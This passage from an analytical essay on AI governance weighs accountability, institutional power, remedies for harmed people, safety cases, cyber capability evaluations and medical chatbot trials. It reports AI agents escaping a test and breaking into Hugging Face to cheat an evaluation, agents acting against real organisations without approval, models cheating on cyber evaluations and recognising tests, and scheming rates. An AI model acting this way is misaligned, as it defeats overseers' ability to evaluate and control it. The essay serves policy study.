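Some philosophers deny that such a "responsibility gap" exists. Those who accept it rely on the old principle that people are to blame only for what they control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates the principle with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. An AI developer will often struggle to meet these conditions. It may be unable to predict which strange behaviour training will produce, but after experiments like the one on insecure code, it can hardly claim to have expected none. The developer can then be at fault for ignoring an early warning or giving the model access it did not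 need.

Accountability also doesn't require blame. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who considers an organisation accountable when it has an enforceable duty to explain itself to an outside body, answer questions and possibly face a penalty. They allow that this duty may fall on someone who did not directly cause the harm, for instance someone with the money to compensate the victim or the knowledge to explain what happened. Such a rule can get an injured person compensated even if nobody foresaw the injury, but it will not prevent the next one unless someone also finds out why the model behaved as it did.

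### Whom an obedient system serves

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that we would not be safe even if every AI system did exactly what the people in charge of it wanted. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), a column that the Oman Observer reprinted, he imagines the year before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most mental work. AI is already very powerful but remains under human control, and he calls whoever controls it Corporation X.

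A hypothetical Corporation X could use its AI to destroy democracy, either deliberately or unintentionally, by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to function. Safeguards inside the model would not help, since the company could still use its technology however it wanted. Acemoglu doubts that a rival Corporation Y would help either, because competition might make both companies more ruthless. He concludes that societies need much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and stronger democratic action to hold governments to account.

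Part of this argument is true by definition, because Acemoglu stipulates that AI will not act autonomously before a certain date, and that the date moves earlier if it does. In 2024 he thought it highly unlikely that general intelligence was on the way. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, so the period in which humans are fully in control may already be ending. His point about power still holds. A company that controls its AI perfectly gains all the power the AI can provide, and aligning the AI with the company's wishes does not limit how the company uses that power.

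Some technical researchers agree. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), Casper observes that engineers have virtually solved the alignment problem for nuclear technology, since power stations reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. Casper argues that alignment could make AI safe only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if AI's wider effects on society caused no catastrophe. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch warns that no technical field, including alignment, is guaranteed to help humanity regardless of who applies its results.

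In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published before the Bletchley summit, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised the question of power. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and they judged the technical agenda inadequate. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar tells developers to ask whether they use their power appropriately, and then whether they should have it at all. He also wants engineering to continue alongside institutional work. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that he opened a workshop there by calling for deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

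Safety researchers can fairly say that they never ignored the problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes concentration of power among its catastrophic risks and warns that AI could entrench a totalitarian regime. It also says that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might make terrorism less likely but would worsen inequality of power. Proposals to restrict access to dangerous models or to break up Corporation X therefore need to address both risks.

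A reader who replied to Casper's essay compared alignment research to designing maximum-security biological laboratories. The reader argued that good precautions were worth inventing even though some scientists study dangerous viruses without them, and that one group could develop the precautions while another campaigned to make laboratories use them. Casper answered that he was not against alignment research, but that the frontier companies gave it more attention than its usefulness justified. He thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at it. He wrote that in March 2025, and the break-in of July 2026 counts against that judgment.

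The institutions that Acemoglu wants would also depend on successful engineering. A court order to stop a company from doing something with its AI works only if the company can make the AI stop. If the company has lost control, the judge can fine it or imprison its directors, but the harm continues. An AI that nobody controls is therefore no more accountable than one controlled by a tyrant. Technical control makes it possible to hold the owner to account, but also more urgent, because it gives the owner more power.

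### What an injured person can claim

Domino and Weedon argue that the usual language of AI risk leaves out the people AI harms. Someone who has lost her income because of a faulty AI system probably cares little about capability thresholds. She wants to know what happened and to get her money. Companies speak more readily of "mitigations" and "safeguards", which are meant to reduce risk, than of rights and remedies, which concern what they owe people.

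Domino and Weedon use the example of a dispute from June 2026, when a United States government export control order led Anthropic to suspend access to its new models. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could unlock offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions without having given a clear process or standard of evidence. According to Domino and Weedon, the discussion focused on capabilities and thresholds, and Anthropic followed it with a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. They think the discussion neglected the consequences for users and developers and the weaknesses of the institutions involved.

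Rights also differ from risk limits because they belong to each person rather than applying to a rate. Suppose a parliament allowed the benefits agency to penalise 0.1 per cent of honest claimants by mistake. With careful reviewers and the better model, the agency wrongly penalises 990 of 990,000 honest claimants, so it would meet the limit exactly, but each of the 990 would still be entitled to her money.

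In Britain, such people may have trouble getting it, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), a report by a committee of both houses of Parliament. The committee found the law patchy and confused, and reported that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. It also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. This resembles Elish's crumple zone, with a small company or a local council in place of the operator. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, says the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

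Campaigners make similar demands. *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human rights advocates for Just Security, calls for rules on liability and remedy that courts and oversight bodies can enforce. In October 2026, a coalition of 80 organisations and experts endorsed APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter*, which asks governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance.

An engineer could answer that a right to a remedy is of little use to a claimant who cannot prove that the system caused her loss. The parliamentary committee complained that AI systems are opaque, so it is unclear why they produced a given result. Singhal would reverse the burden of proof. A developer that kept its methods closed would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm, while one that registered its practices with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. This would help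 claimants, but closed developers would sometimes pay for harm they had not caused, because they can't always explain their models' behaviour either. Singhal accepts that his proposal would slow development.

Remedies also come after the harm. The agency can repay a missed benefit with interest, but courts cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough catastrophe might destroy the courts themselves. The case for remedy is therefore strongest for the social harms its supporters usually have in mind, and weakest for the disasters that worry many supporters of the technical-safety position.

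### Critics who reject the word "safety"

Supporters of the human-safety position generally want to widen AI safety to include discrimination, surveillance and job loss. Some critics would rather campaign under a different term. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, explained why in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), published two weeks after Kamala Harris's speech in London. Many campaigners had welcomed her broad definition of safety. Chen feared that it would turn political questions into administrative ones, and that governments would produce standards and reporting requirements without addressing the endless surveillance and the decline of workers' power that, in his view, make AI profitable.

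Chen bases the warning on a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa about civil rights in the United States. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence by the state look legitimate. The aim shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and reformers debated whether officials had followed the correct procedure when they searched, imprisoned or executed someone. Chen expects AI campaigners to end up in the same position, able to demand a better audit but unable to challenge the business that the auditors inspect.

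An employer might use AI to monitor warehouse staff and pick out slow workers for dismissal. A supporter of the human-safety position would ask whether the system discriminates, whether a manager reviews each dismissal and whether the worker can appeal. Chen would ask whether the employer should be watching its staff all day in the first place. He would add that a fair appeals process makes the monitoring seem more respectable, which makes it harder to oppose.

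Other critics share some of this worry without giving up on safety or risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is drifting towards technocratic practices that suit large companies and their technical experts. It proposes bringing more kinds of expertise into risk management, which Chen would probably see as more administration. Khlaaf and West want to restore the strict meaning "safety" has in engineering. The Just Security article combines the two approaches, since it calls for liability and remedies but also says that AI is unwelcome in some areas of life.

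Chen's evidence is a single historical parallel, and it is hard to tell whether the word "safety" narrowed the reforms of the 1940s or whether bolder reforms lacked enough support. He also agrees that AI should be safe, and credits the people who are strengthening privacy and reducing bias. Governments have attached new institutes and budgets to the word, and abandoning it would leave these to people with a narrower idea of what safety means. Even an outright ban has to be administered. If a city prohibits face recognition in public places, an official still has to find out which cameras use it and make their owners turn it off.

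## The engineering case for governing the AI system itself

An official who enforces a ban on face recognition needs a way to tell which cameras use it, and an engineer has to provide one. Supporters of the technical-safety position think all AI governance depends on technical work in this way. Many of them agree that companies should answer for harm, but they argue that institutions that wait for complaints will often act too late, and that to act at all they will need facts about the AI system that only technical work can provide.

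### Harm before release

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a pattern he kept seeing in policy proposals, in which a company builds an AI system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This suits cars, because a faulty brake line is little threat to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa thinks it fails for advanced AI, which can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. The system might exploit a weakness in the hardware or manipulate an employee into helping it. It may have no customers at that stage, so rules about how people use a product would have nothing to apply to.

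In 2023 this was mostly a forecast. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has also disclosed that AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, without anybody's approval. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through the software or suppliers it relies on. Testing a capable model is evidently hazardous in itself, even when a public body does it.

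A supporter of the human-safety position can answer that a laboratory is an institution too. It has managers, staff and neighbours, and Leveson's idea of a sociotechnical system easily includes them. A regulator could inspect it, require it to report accidents and make it pay for damage. That seems right, so the objection defeats only versions of the human-safety position that begin with users' complaints. But much of the inspector's rulebook would still be about the AI system, because the inspector would have to know how well the laboratory had isolated its network, what the agents had permission to do and whether anyone could stop them.

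Korzekwa's other argument, which is more awkward for engineers, is that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a finished system, because behaviour during testing is a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. In one of his examples, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His program measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's particular inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

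Current models pose similar problems. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier exercise, an agent confined to one of its test environments identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of the human operators. If models can recognise tests this easily, approving them on the basis of a test just before release is a weak safeguard, and this is the regime many supporters of technical safety have in mind. Korzekwa offers no alternative regime, and he accepts that product-safety rules may help alongside other measures. His argument supports controlling how developers train and contain their models more than it supports adding another test before release.

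### Harm that nobody can repair

Remedies come too late for the worst harms, and engineers add a calculation that makes the problem look worse. Suppose a check stops 99 per cent of attempts to use an AI system for a serious attack, and 500 people make independent attempts. The chance that the check stops all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.007 = 0.993, or 99.3 per cent.

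A success becomes more likely than not by the 69th attempt.

On average, five of the 500 attempts succeed. If each one steals somebody's password, the five victims can claim their losses, and a legislature might reasonably tolerate that rate. If a successful attempt starts an epidemic, however, the average matters little because the first success does the damage. Keeping the chance of any success to 1 per cent would require a check that misses only about one attempt in 50,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a check was that good, a tester would need about 150,000 attempts without a miss.

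The same sum counts against the engineers' favourite safeguard. A model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests is also a check that stops 99 per cent of attempts, and 500 people will almost certainly get past it. The assumption of independence may even flatter the model. An attacker who finds a form of words that works can reuse it or pass it on, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. (Independence can also err the other way. If all 500 people copy the same failed request from the same website, they have in effect made one attempt.)

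Adding a second check helps, but how much it helps depends on what it catches among the attempts that the first one missed:

| Protection | Attempts that get through | Chance that at least one of 500 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One check that stops 99% | 1 in 100 | 99.3% |
| A second check stops half of the rest | 1 in 200 | 91.8% |
| A second check stops 90% of the rest | 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% |
| A second check stops 99% of the rest | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |

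A second check adds little protection if it shares the weaknesses of the first, which could easily happen when a developer guards a model with a filter built from a similar model. In *Position*, a paper on limiting what models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort the available controls into three layers: the training data, the training process, and the software around the finished model. They conclude that no layer is enough by itself, because each tends to fail in its own way.

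The controls least likely to share a model's weaknesses are often outside the AI system. A laboratory supplier can check who is ordering, and a bank can hold a large transfer for a day. The arithmetic therefore supports using several layers of control, including some run by institutions, but it doesn't support giving priority to controls on the model.

Accountability can also work before a disaster, since a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to prevent it. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that does damage worth ten times its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. For harms of that size, liability isn't enough without rules that apply beforehand, and those rules have to cover what the company may build and how it must guard it.

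### How far cyber capabilities have come

These calculations matter more if models can do serious damage, and evidence that they can do so through cyberattacks has grown quickly. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised a far better protected network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had not deliberately left a way into the network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

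*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier Astra model, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model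 solved any challenge in the top category.

Even with those reservations, the pace is a problem for institutions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could finish with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November 2025 estimate. If a parliament took two years to pass a law and the faster trend held, models could finish tasks about 34 times as long when the law came into force as when a minister proposed it. Lawmakers who wait for a court to establish how a capability causes harm will be regulating a model that is no longer in use.

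The human-safety side can also reply that whether a break-in hurts anyone depends on the target. A hospital with good backups and a rehearsed plan loses an afternoon, while one without them loses its patient records. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of the test network, responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The most immediate official advice after the test was therefore for the people such a model might attack.

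### Fixing a fault at the source

One general-purpose model may run inside thousands of products, and many of the firms that sell them cannot alter it. Suppose 2,000 firms each sell a product built on a model that gives dangerous advice about drug doses. If each firm has to add its own safeguard, and 95 per cent of them do so properly, 100 products remain dangerous. If the developer corrects the model on its own servers, all 2,000 products improve on the same day. The regulator also has one company to inspect instead of 2,000.

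This is the best practical reason to begin with developers, and it applies to some social harms too. In the hospital case, the model was wrongly designed to use cost as a measure of illness. Correcting the design would have helped patients at every hospital that bought the product. But no update from the vendor would help claimants in the hypothetical benefits case who lose their income because the agency's own procedure is to stop payments before reviewing the flags.

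Correcting a model at the source also changes a component of products that other people have already tested. A hospital that approved its software with last month's model may not know how this month's model behaves with the same staff and screens. If the correction makes the model refuse more often, a doctor may lose an answer she had come to depend on. Leveson's warning about interactions applies to repairs as much as to original designs. Downstream firms therefore need notice of a change and time to test it, which delays a fix that was meant to be quick.

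Open models set a firmer limit, because a developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that anyone who runs such a model can remove its external filters and wear away its built-in safeguards with further training. Training often suppresses an ability without erasing it, so the ability can return. Siddiqui and colleagues think the most robust defence for open models is to keep the dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute assessed this method on open models that work with proteins and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

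Correcting one company's model also doesn't oblige its rivals to correct theirs. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. If the more recent gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, an open model with similar abilities would appear between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that it can't predict from this finding whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in performance. Still, a government that relies on a few leading developers to act carefully should probably assume that this only delays wider access to such abilities, and use the time to strengthen the hospitals and banks that attackers would target.

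### What a regulator can measure

A law that requires developers to label AI-generated images is hard to enforce if the labels are easy to remove. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) cites watermarking as a policy that became popular before anybody knew whether the available methods could do what policymakers wanted. The paper uses the term "technical AI governance" for the analysis and tools that help institutions govern AI. Such work can show where a government needs to step in, help it compare its options, or give it a means of enforcement.

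Reuel and colleagues sort the work by what a regulator must be able to do, and by whether it does this to data, computing hardware, models or deployed products. They identify six main capacities. A regulator of the invented benefits agency would need something from each:

| Capacity | What the regulator would need |
|---|---|
| Assessment | The rate of wrong flags, broken down by group |
| Access | The agency's records of whom it penalised and what happened to them |
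| Verification | Proof that the agency runs the same model that testers examined |
| Security | Protection against anyone stealing the model or tampering with it |
| Operationalisation | A precise rule to replace "treat claimants fairly" |
| Ecosystem monitoring | A list of the other agencies that use the model |

Many of the tools for frontier models do not exist yet, and those that do become outdated. The AI Security Institute has shown that a model's measured capability changes with the amount of computing power the tester allows it, so two honest laboratories can report different results for the same model. Siddiqui and colleagues consider it an open problem to certify that a model lacks an ability and has not merely failed to display it. The December cyber test took five months to build, and the two Astra models succeeded in every run the first time the institute tested them on it. Henry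 de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The test gave the government important information about those two models, but it can't measure how much more capable a stronger model is.

Supporters of the human-safety position can accept nearly all of this. An institution that holds others to account needs instruments, and two rows in the table mostly concern the agency's own files and customers. An auditor wouldn't need to see the model to count the honest people who lost their payments. Measuring visible outcomes is often cheaper than measuring the system, and closer to what the public cares about. Technical access matters more before harm has happened, or when the agency disputes what caused it.

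Reuel and colleagues do not count work that directly makes AI systems safer as technical AI governance, and they warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are really about values. They describe many of the tools in their catalogue as speculative and say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, a device that lets a regulator see what a large data centre is computing could let a government spy on people with legitimate uses for the same hardware. The catalogue is a strong reason for the regulator to employ engineers, but it gives little guidance on whether those engineers should look at the developer before the hospital.

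### Duties that a test can settle

Engineers also complain that social harms are difficult to turn into testable duties, and fairness is an example. Suppose the benefits agency works in two districts, and that 1 per cent of claimants commit fraud in the first and 3 per cent in the second. The model catches every fraudster and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants in both districts, so its error rates are equal. But 83 per cent of the people it flags in the first district are honest, compared with 62 per cent in the second. To make those shares equal while still catching all the fraud, the agency would have to flag honest people at different rates in the two districts. An engineer told to "treat the districts equally" can't comply until someone decides which of these measures should be equal.

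Once a legislature has chosen, the duty can be tested like any other. Some kinds of bias are also easy to look for. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) mention running several copies of a system on slightly different inputs, which for the agency might mean submitting the same claim under different surnames. Other social harms are hard to test this way. Nobody has a test that shows when a company has gained too much power, or when a chatbot's persuasion becomes manipulation.

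Technical duties can also be imprecise. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The company has no instrument for measuring "many" or "hardened". In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra model was Critical, and by November it had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. These were judgments based on evidence, like a court's decision about whether a doctor took reasonable care.

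The objection still identifies a practical danger, that an agency will enforce whatever it can measure. A regulator with a good test for hacking and none for manipulation will probably spend its budget on hacking, even if manipulation does more harm. Reuel and colleagues list translating governance goals into requirements and evaluating a system's effects after release among their open problems. Both are technical projects that supporters of the human-safety position have good reason to fund.

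### Engineers who want a named use

Engineers do not all take the same side. Those who certify aircraft, reactors and medical devices usually work on what some call downstream safety, which means judging a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. Researchers on frontier models mostly work on upstream safety, looking for properties that could matter in any setting, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* treats an understanding of context as a prerequisite for every other safety concept, and the causes of harm it describes range from how a supplier collected its data to what users and society do with the result.

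Bloomfield and Rushby state the downstream view most bluntly. They want engineers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the "safe use of AI" instead. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They argue that testing is not enough for a critical system, because its engineers also need to know how it works and how it fails, and nobody knows this about a large neural network. Engineers should therefore treat the AI as an untrusted black box and surround it with independent checks that can block its output while it runs. On this view, a regulator should target the deployed system and its setting.

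Bloomfield and Rushby's method suits a car or a logistics system, where engineers can tell from the system's purpose which hazards to look for. They admit that the method gets harder to apply as the AI takes over more of the work. For a general agent that can do almost any job a person does at a computer, it is difficult to say what a correct result would be, let alone check for one. The checker will then often have to be another AI model, and Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be demonstrably more reliable than the model it checks. Demonstrating that requires evaluating a model, so the method still involves part of the upstream work.

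In October 2025 they also dismissed existential risk as remote, and thought concentrating on it amounted to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. The incidents and test results of 2026 have made that position harder to maintain. But they were more urgently concerned about systems "only a little more powerful" than those of the day acting together with people, and the events of 2026 fit that description quite well.

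The disagreement among engineers is clearest over safety cases, which Britain formally introduced for the nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To make one, engineers describe the system and its surroundings, list the hazards, and estimate the risk of each. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest, and then somebody decides whether to tolerate the remaining risk. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. For a railway carriage, the claim at the top might be that passengers cannot fall from a moving train. Narrower claims about the doors, the locks and the guard's training sit below it, with test results and design records at the bottom, so a sceptic can trace any claim to its evidence.

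Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their frontier safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI safety cases share the name of traditional ones but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is about timing. Work on a traditional safety case begins with the first designs and continues until the operator retires the system. AI developers typically start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they say, test flights without a crash would not be enough, because confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development. For a language model, those decisions would include which texts to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

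They also ask who picks the hazards. One influential AI framework covers large-scale devastation, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It leaves out the psychological harm that a flattering chatbot might do to one person at a time. A published template places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

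Finally, Feakins and colleagues want each case to record the remaining risk and name a risk owner, the person or body responsible for accepting it or spending more to reduce it. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Even after this large improvement, a risk owner would have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If an agent schemed in 1 per cent of its tasks in ordinary use, and the tasks were independent, the probability that it would scheme at least once in 500 tasks would be 99.3 per cent.

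The criticism is persuasive about form but less so about substance. The AI Security Institute was already defining a safety case in 2024 as an argument about a particular training or deployment context, so AI researchers had not forgotten development altogether, and Feakins and colleagues concede that some later work discusses it briefly. Their worked example covers dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It rightly has branches for development, release and afterwards, but much of its evidence is an "X%" improvement with the figure still to be filled in. They expect many of the numerical methods of traditional safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. A better argument tree will show where evidence is missing, but upstream researchers will still have to find it.

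Growing capabilities may bring the two groups together anyway. In November 2024 the institute published a template for an "inability" argument, which is the argument that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A developer could make that argument without knowing much about its customers, since none of them could use such a model to hack. Nobody can make it for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards hold, that monitors detect misuse in time and that the right people have access. Each of these depends on where and how people use the model.

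The developer could state the conditions under which its evidence applies, and each deployer could show that it meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar proposal, urging developers to share their assurance material with the people who are responsible for the risk downstream. For the benefits agency, the vendor's case might hold only if a trained reviewer reads every flagged file before a payment stops. The agency would then have to produce the reviewers, the training records and the dates.

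## Experiments on whether better models make people safer

The vendor's test scores and the agency's training records are indirect evidence of what will happen to a claimant. An experiment can measure this more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or something else, so a large difference in how the groups fare is probably due to the system. Many of these experiments come from medicine, where experts can usually agree on a right answer.

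### Patients and chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues posted a first version in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each. Each of 1,298 adults in the UK chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

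Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever it would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or its own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table includes the control group's 47 per cent from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
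|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from participants using a model |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, although the chatbot nearly always named one when given all the details. Part of this gap came from incomplete information in users' messages. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69 per cent of the time, and in 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7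 per cent.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether the usual tests would have predicted users' poor results. They picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with a second model playing the patient, which named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but how well it did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it.

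This is the best experimental evidence that a good model does not by itself make its users safer, but it weakens the technical-safety position less than the headline figures suggest. The biggest gap is in naming conditions, and a patient who has never heard of meningitis is still safe if she goes to hospital. The models alone were right about where to seek care only 56.3 per cent of the time, so a better model could have helped. Poor conversation is also partly a fault in the model, since a doctor asks about important symptoms instead of waiting for the patient to mention them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that exam-style tests begin after somebody has put the problem into words, and proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions first, which is a skill engineers could work on.

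The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a role, without the pain or fear of a real emergency. The data are more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

### Newer models and real clinics

The closest repeat of the Oxford study is a Chinese trial that aimed to recruit 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to the registry record on Syfrah (2025), participants read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, and then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine before answering again. Asking for a first guess improves on the Oxford design because it lets researchers measure how much each person gained from the tool. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

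Some tests of 2026 products did not involve users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Changing the format of the cases and the instructions raised their combined score from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent. Neither study shows what a frightened person would have typed, or whether they would have followed the advice.

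Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a trial in which doctors followed every conversation. No conversation met the researchers' preset criteria for a safety stop, but the doctors stepped in to correct or supplement up to six of them. Google's parent company paid for the trial, which ran in a single hospital without a comparison group. The results are encouraging for chatbots supervised by doctors but provide little evidence about unsupervised ones.

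A much larger trial measured what happened to patients afterwards. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The model read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

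Officers with the model wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers worked without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the model may have had a modest benefit or none. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious for clinics that already audited their care and had few failures to prevent.

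Trained users sometimes gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, 77.5 per cent of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4 per cent without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Medical students may benefit because they know enough to describe a case properly and recognise a good answer, but not enough to reach it alone. The Oxford participants often couldn't describe a case properly, and the specialists didn't need the help.

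The gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it can also protect the public. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models during eight weeks of laboratory work relevant to biological misuse. The models scored well on biology benchmarks, but 5.2 per cent of the novices with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. On computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models did better than those without, but often did worse than the models alone.

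If the Oxford study is evidence that good scores overstate a model's benefits, then alarming scores can overstate its dangers too, because in both cases a person has to turn the model's answer into action. That protection disappears when an agent acts on its own. In the AI Security Institute's December test, the two Astra models broke into a network without a person having to act on their answers, so their capability translated directly into results.

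### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

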